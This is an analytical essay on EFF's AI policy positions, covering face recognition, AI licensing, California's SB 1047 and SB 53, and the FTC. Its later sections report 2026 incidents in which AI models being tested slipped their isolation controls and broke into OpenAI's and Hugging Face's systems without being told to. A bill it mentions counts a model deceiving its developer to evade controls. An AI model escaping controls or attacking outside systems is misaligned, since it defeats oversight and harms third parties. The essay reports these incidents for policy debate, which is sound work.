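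The fifteen cases on the ACLU's list are few compared with the number of searches. The FBI's system alone had handled 152,500 searches by 2019, according to Biometric Update's *FBI and TSA legal footing criticized at House committee facial recognition hearings*. But nobody knows how many cases are missing from the list. The police who sought Williams's arrest did not tell the court that they had relied on face recognition, and the ACLU did not add her 2021 arrest to its list until 2026.

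A careful investigation would have caught the mistake in most of these cases, so defenders of the technology can reasonably blame the officers. EFF replies that police have had the chance to investigate carefully. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites a *Washington Post* investigation which found that officers routinely ignored rules treating a match as only a lead, and arrested the top candidate. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, had such a rule when they obtained a warrant for Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles from the crime. Their only other evidence was that a witness had picked him from a set of photos. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that this was weak confirmation because the software had chosen Dillon for his resemblance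 to the suspect, while the other photos were random fillers. At least seven of the known wrongful arrests involved a line-up tainted in this way.

Detroit has tried a stricter rule under a settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police wrongly arrested in 2020. Officers may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face recognition match and a photo line-up. Indiana has enacted a similar protection. Yu and Wessler list three wrongful arrests by Detroit police, all before the settlement, the last in February 2023. This is mildly encouraging, though such cases can take years to surface. The risk of error is therefore at least as good a reason to firmly require independent evidence as it is to ban the technology.

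### The case against accurate face recognition

EFF's second argument is that government face surveillance is harmful "even under strict regulations or if the technology was 100% accurate", as its director of federal affairs, India McKinney, put it. If this argument is right, more accurate software would make the problem worse. People cannot leave their faces at home or replace them like a stolen card. A camera outside a mosque or a clinic can reveal someone's beliefs or illness, and people who expect the police to identify them may stay away from a protest. EFF notes that in 2015 Baltimore police used face recognition on people protesting against police violence.

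The clearest current US example is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use to photograph people in the street and search for their identities. By February 2026 immigration agents had scanned faces 100,000 times, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure that EFF cites. ICE does not have to let anyone opt out, and it keeps each photograph for 15 years.

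Police argue that a face is sometimes their only lead. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that commercial services let investigators search billions of photos for an unknown suspect. In 2018, police in Maryland used a face search to identify the man who had killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper and would not give his name. It is much harder to say how often face recognition solves crimes that police would not have solved without it. Mills reports that some critics see no clear evidence that it reduces crime enough to justify its drawbacks. Still, a ban would leave some crimes unsolved, and EFF does not address this in its guide to writing bans.

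Lawmakers could instead allow face searches under tight rules. *H.R. 4695* (congress.wiki, 2025), a House bill, would require police to log searches, undergo audits and test their software for bias. Colorado and Washington State already require a warrant or court order for some uses, including continuous surveillance. EFF doubts that such rules are effective, and some evidence supports that doubt. The GAO (2021) told the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to assess the risks of the outside systems its staff used, but by March 2026 the bureau still had not done so. The Florida system that misidentified Dillon has also been used to try to identify peaceful protesters, and nobody audits it for misuse, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

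Bans on face recognition have also proved incomplete or temporary. After San Francisco's ban, the city's police sent other agencies a bulletin with a suspect's photo, then used the result of a face search that one of those agencies ran. New Orleans relaxed its ban in 2022 to let police use face recognition when investigating violent crime. California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras, which EFF had supported, expired after three years. EFF concludes that a ban must also cover matches obtained from others, and that any resident should be able to sue over a violation. Berkeley's ordinance covers such matches, and Oakland's lets residents sue. Both provisions are sensible, but they could also be used to enforce a warrant requirement.

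EFF accepts warrants as adequate protection for phone records and location data, so it needs a reason to reject them for face recognition. The best reason is that searching for one suspect requires a database of everyone else's faceprints, which a later government could use for another purpose. This argument is strong against live cameras and galleries of driving-licence photos, but weaker against a judge-approved search that compares a killer's picture with existing mugshots.

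### Clearview AI and public photographs

Clearview AI, a US company, copied billions of photographs from public websites, made faceprints from them, and sold police the ability to search them. EFF generally defends the right to copy public web pages. It argued in a court fight between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ that copying them is not computer hacking, and it defends AI developers who copy the web without permission. But when the ACLU sued Clearview under Illinois's biometric law, EFF filed a brief disputing Clearview's claim that the law was unconstitutional.

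EFF accepted in its brief that the First Amendment gives some protection to making faceprints, because making them is a way of gathering and creating information. But EFF argued for a less demanding test than courts apply to limits on public debate, since Clearview's faceprints served its commercial interests and did not address a public issue. EFF said Illinois's consent rule passed that test because it protects people's privacy, their freedom to speak and gather without being identified, and their data from theft. The case ended in 2022 with a settlement that barred Clearview from selling its database to most private companies.

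EFF's two positions are compatible if making the faceprint is wrong but copying the photo is not. A faceprint exists to single out one person, whereas a language model mostly learns patterns shared by many texts. Copyright protects the photographer, while the Illinois law protects the person in the picture. The distinction would be less clear if a general-purpose model trained on public photos learned to name strangers. EFF's consent rule could then apply to the training itself, even though fair use might excuse the copying.

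### Automated decisions and human review

EFF's objections to face recognition resemble its objections to automated decision-making, the use of software to make or shape decisions about people. Its staff don't want governments to use AI in decisions such as arrests and deportations. In its general policy, which is less absolute, EFF accepts that automated systems "can be useful" but says that any system a government uses for consequential decisions must be interpretable, explainable and auditable. Many popular kinds of AI don't meet that standard, because nobody can explain why a large neural network gave one family a higher risk score than another.

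Governments often answer that a person makes the final decision. In his June 2026 testimony to Congress, Guariglia called the likely result "rubber-stamping," because officials lack the time to check the software's conclusion, aren't required to, or don't care. Psychologists call a related problem automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over contrary evidence. *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit* applies this idea to police searches. Before Kimberlee Williams's wrongful arrest, for example, a person reviewed the match, but he began with the name the software supplied and looked for a resemblance.

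This shows that human review can fail, but not whether people decide better without software. Caseworkers and detectives had biases before they used it. EFF's work on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, also leaves open whether people would do better without AI. EFF sued for records of a pilot programme in which AI helps to evaluate requests for certain treatments, and obtained about 1,000 pages. EFF says they show widespread delays, denials of care and reports of patient harm. Some of that harm may come from requiring patients to seek approval at all, whether AI or a person reviews the request. Isolating the AI's effect would require comparing its recommendations with those of doctors reviewing the same files.

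When employers and landlords use automated decisions, EFF asks for transparency, a fair chance to contest the decisions, and checks for bias. It called Colorado's AI Act a good step but wanted stronger enforcement. It also supported California's "No Robo Bosses Act", a bill to limit automated management of workers, which the governor vetoed in 2025.

### Joining up personal data

Guariglia's testimony also covered what AI could do with records that agencies already hold or can buy. He pointed out that the many hours of work needed to follow one person used to help protect privacy. Agencies can now use a language model to combine scattered records with little work. In his example, the model infers that someone belongs to a particular mosque from visits to the mosque's website, reactions to its social media posts, and the location of the person's phone during prayers. Each record reveals little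 alone, and agencies don't need a judge to find probable cause before combining them.

He described police "real-time crime centers", which merge information from many sources, sometimes hundreds, as an early form of this in the United States. What he said about federal agencies is more of a forecast, partly because secrecy prevents outsiders from checking what they do. EFF opposes any use of generative AI for mass government surveillance, which was also an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

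The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which Guariglia backed in the same testimony, would limit the supply of data by closing the data broker loophole. In the mosque example, this would remove the phone's location but leave the public posts. Guariglia also asked Congress to reform Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the National Security Agency makes companies hand over messages. The programme targets foreigners abroad but also collects Americans' messages, and the FBI has searched for the messages of at least several thousand Americans without a warrant. Both reforms would narrow the problem, but neither would stop an agency from running AI on data it had collected lawfully.

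### European Digital Rights and the EU's AI Act

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of civil-liberties groups whose non-European members include EFF. Both oppose biometric mass surveillance, but they would ban different things. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) demanded a ban on scanning people in publicly accessible places, live or from recordings, whether by police or by a supermarket. It accepted one-to-one checks that a person knowingly takes part in, such as at a passport gate. EFF is more lenient about companies but stricter about governments, whose use of face recognition it also opposes in airports.

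EDRi's definition weakens one of EFF's reasons for opposing bans on private use. EFF worries that a ban would prevent a campaigner from demonstrating the software on a volunteer in a café. EDRi's ban covers only systems that can scan people who have not presented themselves for scanning, so a demonstration on one willing person would remain legal.

The EU's AI Act gave EDRi part of what it wanted. Mills reports that since February 2, 2025, the Act has prohibited the untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, as Clearview did. It also bans police from identifying people live in public places, with exceptions such as finding a missing child or preventing a specific, imminent terrorist attack. EDRi had criticised the first draft of that ban because it covered only live identification, applied only to police and contained broad exceptions.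 All three limits remain in some form, and police may still search recorded footage under certain conditions.

The United Kingdom, outside the EU, has no equivalent ban. In August 2026, Collings announced in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live* that EFF and seven other groups had asked Nottinghamshire Police to abandon a planned roll-out of live face recognition.

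## Government licensing, catastrophic risk and AI legislation

A government licensing law would bar developers from building or releasing an AI model without official permission. EFF has opposed such licensing since 2023, along with laws aimed mainly at catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or damage caused by AI. In 2026, after models being tested broke into other organisations' computers, EFF began to describe security rules it could accept for AI developers. It still wants lawmakers to put present harms first.

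### The 2023 framework for Congress

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. That July, EFF took the opposite view in *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper for Congress. EFF rejected the idea that regulation is needed to avoid catastrophe. It argued that existing laws often cover the harms people fear and that Congress can pass targeted laws for any new harms.

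EFF's answer is weak on catastrophic risk. Laws against murder and terrorism already cover someone who makes a deadly virus with a chatbot's help, but the threat of prison does little to deter a person who is willing to die, and EFF did not explain what would stop such a person.

The EFF wrote that blanket limits on computing power would damage innovation and be nearly impossible to enforce. It is right about enforcement for ordinary computing, but training a frontier model is easier to police because it takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, and few companies own one. Even so, a limit would weaken over time, since developers keep getting the same ability from less computing.

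EFF's main objection to government licensing is the cost of compliance, which it expects would leave AI development to the largest companies. In its 2023 guide for judging bills, EFF also objected on free speech grounds, arguing that nobody would let the government control access to printing presses and that a licensing agency would presumably decide in advance what AI tools may express. Congress could weaken the first objection by exempting all but the most expensive models, though the rule would still protect a few incumbents from new competitors. An exemption would not answer the free speech objection, which applies to any requirement to get permission, provided that courts treat releasing a model as speech.

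Supporters of government licensing reply that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that users find ways around its safeguards, and that copies cannot be recalled once they spread. If so, the last chance to prevent the harm comes before release, as with a new medicine. The point about copies applies most to open models, which anyone can download and modify. EFF wrote in its framework that open-source AI carries "no inherent danger" and helps outsiders audit the technology. The claim of "no inherent danger" is too strong, because nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. But open models do have real benefits. When an OpenAI model attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026, the defenders reportedly relied on an open model running on their own machines.

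### SB 1047 and "support if amended"

EFF had to apply these views to an actual bill when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more computing power than any developer was then known to have used. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to either determine that it could not enable certain disasters, such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage, or follow a set of safety rules. The developer would have made this judgement without needing an official's approval, so this was not government licensing. The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies.

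EFF (2024) told the state senate in March that its position was "support if amended". It supported CalCompute, provided the state fully funded it and kept it independent of the big technology companies, and wrote that assessing a model's risks "is good practice and should be standard". But it wanted the bill amended to refocus on CalCompute, which would have meant dropping the safety rules that were Wiener's main purpose.

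EFF's complaint about vague terms was fair. The March draft defined a safety incident partly as a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model, without defining either part of that phrase. It also covered any other threat "of comparable severity" to the listed disasters, without specifying who would make the comparison. By August, Wiener had dropped the first phrase and counted only incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, but he kept the clause about comparable severity.

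EFF borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor to show how hard it is to define a safe model. A phishing email may simply remind someone of a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never processes, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The example works for phishing but less well for the disasters in the bill, since a request for help in making a pathogen more infectious reveals much more about its purpose. Hacking falls in between, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws.

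EFF's objection to criminal penalties was partly mistaken. It wrote that the bill would punish developers for failing to predict the future. The bill required developers to certify their determinations under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying, so an honest error would not have been a crime. Wiener removed the perjury provision in August. He also changed the bill to require "reasonable care" from developers, the usual standard in negligence law, and to let the state seek most penalties only after a model had done harm or posed an imminent threat. These changes brought the bill closer to EFF's preference for acting on actual harms.

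EFF worried about two duties the bill would have placed on companies that rent out computing power. The first was to identify customers, keep records for seven years and give them to the state on request. This applied only to customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, so it would have affected very few people, but EFF was right that the bill set no clear limits on when officials could demand the records. The second was to have a way to shut models down, which EFF feared would give the government control over models with legal uses. However, an official would have had to ask a court to order a shutdown, which is a substantial safeguard.

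EFF's last objection was that attention to long-term catastrophe distracts lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs and benefits. The evidence for this is mixed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the month before he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. But in 2025 he signed a law on catastrophic risk and vetoed the bill to limit automated management of workers, though those two decisions prove little. His reasons for vetoing SB 1047 resembled EFF's general approach. He complained that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

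### SB 53 and federal preemption

The 2025 law was SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents, protects employees who raise concerns, and starts planning for CalCompute. It doesn't require an advance determination of safety, customer records or a shutdown capability, so most of EFF's specific objections to SB 1047 don't apply to it, although it is still a law about catastrophic risk.

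Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safety laws, considers SB 53 too weak because it sets no standards for developers' safety plans and requires no outside verification. ARI predicted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without such checks, the state would enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The law's reporting duty may also be narrow. LawAI, a legal research institute, found it "far from clear" that the Hugging Face breach triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois.

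Congress could override state AI laws, which is known as preemption. In a letter opposing an attempt to do so through the annual defence bill, EFF wrote that blocking these laws would serve "a few, deep-pocketed companies" and that it would have the same concerns about a separate bill or an executive order. A House draft from June 2026 was narrower. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

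Such a bar would threaten laws like SB 53 but leave alone most laws on how landlords or employers use AI, which are the kind EFF prefers. In its letter, EFF defends "stronger state AI laws" in general, without distinguishing between the two kinds. That position is coherent, since a group can defend a state's power to pass a law without liking the law. But it means EFF has defended states' power to pass rules that it would advise against under its own framework.

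### Anthropic, the Pentagon and export controls

In 2026 a dispute between the federal government and Anthropic tested EFF's fears about official discretion. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make its models available for all purposes, but the company refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The government then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred agencies and their contractors from dealing with it.

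EFF filed two amicus briefs supporting the company. It argued that the label punished the company for a public refusal and so violated the First Amendment, regardless of the government's national security claims. A court suspended the sanctions while the case continued. Under EFF's argument, the Pentagon can still buy AI from another supplier, but the Constitution limits how far it can penalise a company for speaking out.

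In June the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone. Officials said they feared people would use them to find and exploit software flaws. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) replied that other developers were already catching up with Mythos. Comparable models faced at most a voluntary scheme in which companies offer them to the government for testing 30 days before release. The controls also kept security teams from using the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them.

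The complaint about unequal treatment is persuasive, because a danger that several models share cannot justify restricting only one company, least of all one the government is already fighting in court. EFF's writers were less convincing when they played down the danger, calling the discovery and exploitation of flaws "hardly a new feat" for a language model. In October, however, their colleagues Quintin and McKinney (2026) wrote in *Computer Security Is About to Get a Lot Worse* that flaws able to cripple the whole internet used to appear every few years, and that several potentially as serious had come to light in two weeks.

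The government let Anthropic restore the models on July 1, but officials kept an informal say over releases. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) described the supposedly voluntary framework as licensing in practice and noted that the administration had not published it. Companies and the public therefore could not tell which models it covered. The arrangement is close to what EFF had warned against, but it came about without a licensing statute. A law with published criteria, deadlines and a right to go to court might restrain officials more than having no law did.

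### The FTC's accuracy policy

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed treating some AI models as deceptive products. A developer that trained a model to put undisclosed ideological aims ahead of accuracy would have to change it or display a prominent disclaimer. The FTC's examples included training a model to correct "historical injustices" or to pursue "equity".

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) asked the commission to withdraw the plan. They wrote that accuracy is easy to define for software that diagnoses disease, because doctors can check its answers, but that a chatbot has no neutral version to return to. After the initial training, they argued, developers must still use judgement to teach it how to hold a conversation and which answers people prefer. They compared the plan to an agency ordering a newspaper to change its editorial line or print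 a warning on every page. They added that a later administration could use the same power against models that gave answers it disliked on vaccines or the climate.

In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) also objected that the commission cannot override state laws, such as Colorado's on automated decisions, unless Congress gives it that power. They added that because the commission admitted that the line defining bias "may be difficult to draw", companies would avoid risk by censoring whatever they thought the administration disliked.

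If training choices are protected speech, developers could use the same argument against safety laws. EFF and its partners accepted, however, that the commission may police what AI companies claim about security, how they handle data and how they bill customers, and they thought some disclosure rules could survive in court. A ban on answering certain questions about chemistry would be harder to defend than a duty to keep a model from breaking into other people's computers, which has nothing to do with the opinions a model expresses.

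### The 2026 incidents and EFF's security proposals

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Other companies' models also entered outside systems during tests, including the website of Australia's healthcare system.

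EFF responded in September, when Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) wrote in *EFF to Lawmakers* that stronger isolation and monitoring, both long-standing security practices, could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face breach. They asked lawmakers to focus on "immediate, demonstrated risks" and to close gaps in existing law so that AI companies could not take unreasonable risks with the public's security. In November, McKinney and Python (2026) added in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that developers had failed to notice most of the incidents until long afterwards, because they monitored their tests poorly.

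This is a change from 2023, when EFF's examples of what to regulate were employers, landlords and the courts. EFF now accepts that a law may govern how a developer behaves before it releases anything. The change is consistent with EFF's earlier principles. EFF had always asked for regulation to be based on documented harms, which the breaches are, and connecting a hacking test to the internet is a use of AI like any other.

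EFF's view of catastrophic risk has changed less. On September 18 Newsom ordered California's agencies to draft new safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, and *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (Cirrone, 2026) listed independent audits and an emergency "kill switch" among its aims. *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026) welcomed the order as a way to start a "much-needed dialogue", which falls well short of endorsing a kill switch. The statement said the most immediate concerns were biased decisions by software, not "sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence".

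Two of them, Noble and Hoffman-Andrews, had written about the breaches a day earlier. In those breaches, models that were not superintelligent escaped their developers' control and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, so "sci-fi" is a poor description of the worry. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reported on December 2 that Newsom planned another order, this one to help agencies put new AI regulations into effect faster.

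### The case for binding rules

Consumer groups drew a broader conclusion from the same incidents. Dozens of technology companies responded to the Hugging Face breach by forming a voluntary safety alliance. In a statement titled *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen said the breach should end "the illusion" that such initiatives can replace government action.

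In September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Public Citizen and Consumer Reports, asked Senate leaders to make government safety standards and independent audits mandatory. They also wanted models examined before companies deploy them, even internally, and states left free to go further. They argued that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, so neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether the companies kept their own commitments.

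EFF did not sign, but Public Knowledge did, seven weeks after it had joined EFF against the FTC. A group can therefore oppose official control over what models say and still want binding safety standards. EFF's arguments about printing presses and prior restraint are also weaker against such standards than against government licensing, because an audit restricts publication only if a developer that fails it is barred from releasing its model. The cost of compliance remains a fair objection, though a high threshold would spare small developers.

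Several bills before Congress stop short of licensing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July with a public register of frontier developers. The post explains that three of the four events the bill counts as critical safety incidents need not involve harm, including a developer losing control of a model and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. MeriTalk reported that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. EFF's 2024 worry about who may order a shutdown also applies to that bill, and the export controls have since made it more pressing.

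### Can the law wait for harm?

EFF's approach relies heavily on enforcing laws after something goes wrong, and US negligence law already helps with that. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, developers owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably endanger, and may have to pay for injuries or property damage if they were careless. This prospect also gives them a reason to be careful beforehand.

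The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, objects that victims can't prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence. It proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, as companies that use explosives do. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make lawsuits against AI developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Strict liability should appeal to EFF more than licensing does, because it doesn't require developers to get permission, though the cost of insurance could still hurt small developers.

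No form of liability works for the largest disasters. A company can compensate Hugging Face for a breach, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so its directors have too little financial reason to prevent one. Anyone who thinks such a disaster is at all likely has reason to want rules that apply before it happens. EFF has not estimated the likelihood and has mostly treated the question as a distraction. Mandatory reports of near misses would take little effort and would give both sides evidence before a disaster. They would also fit EFF's demand for documented risks better than a licensing agency would.

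### Is ordinary security practice enough?

EFF's account of the 2026 breaches implies that developers mainly need to do what good security teams already do. The poor monitoring supports this, because a company that doesn't watch its tests has not yet tried a basic precaution. Security researchers have also run hostile software on isolated machines for decades. OpenAI's account is less reassuring, since OpenAI says the models got out "despite existing controls". Both accounts can be true if those controls fell short of good practice, as EFF believes. But a computer virus usually has a fixed set of techniques, whereas a capable model can look for new ones, so isolation that is adequate this year may fail next year.

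OpenAI itself now asks governments for mandatory security requirements and for measures to slow frontier development so that safety can keep up. Isolating models better during tests has no bearing on how fast companies should build stronger ones. Kristoffersen (2026) cautions in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* that the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices like this one. The Brennan Center, a legal group that shares many of EFF's concerns about surveillance, published Toh's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), which calls for safeguards on risky internal uses of advanced models as well as on public releases.

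Good lab practice also doesn't stop criminals from using a model after its release. EFF proposes securing their likely targets, but this depends on hospitals and small companies fixing flaws at least as fast as attackers can find them. Quintin and McKinney's October report suggests that this is getting harder.
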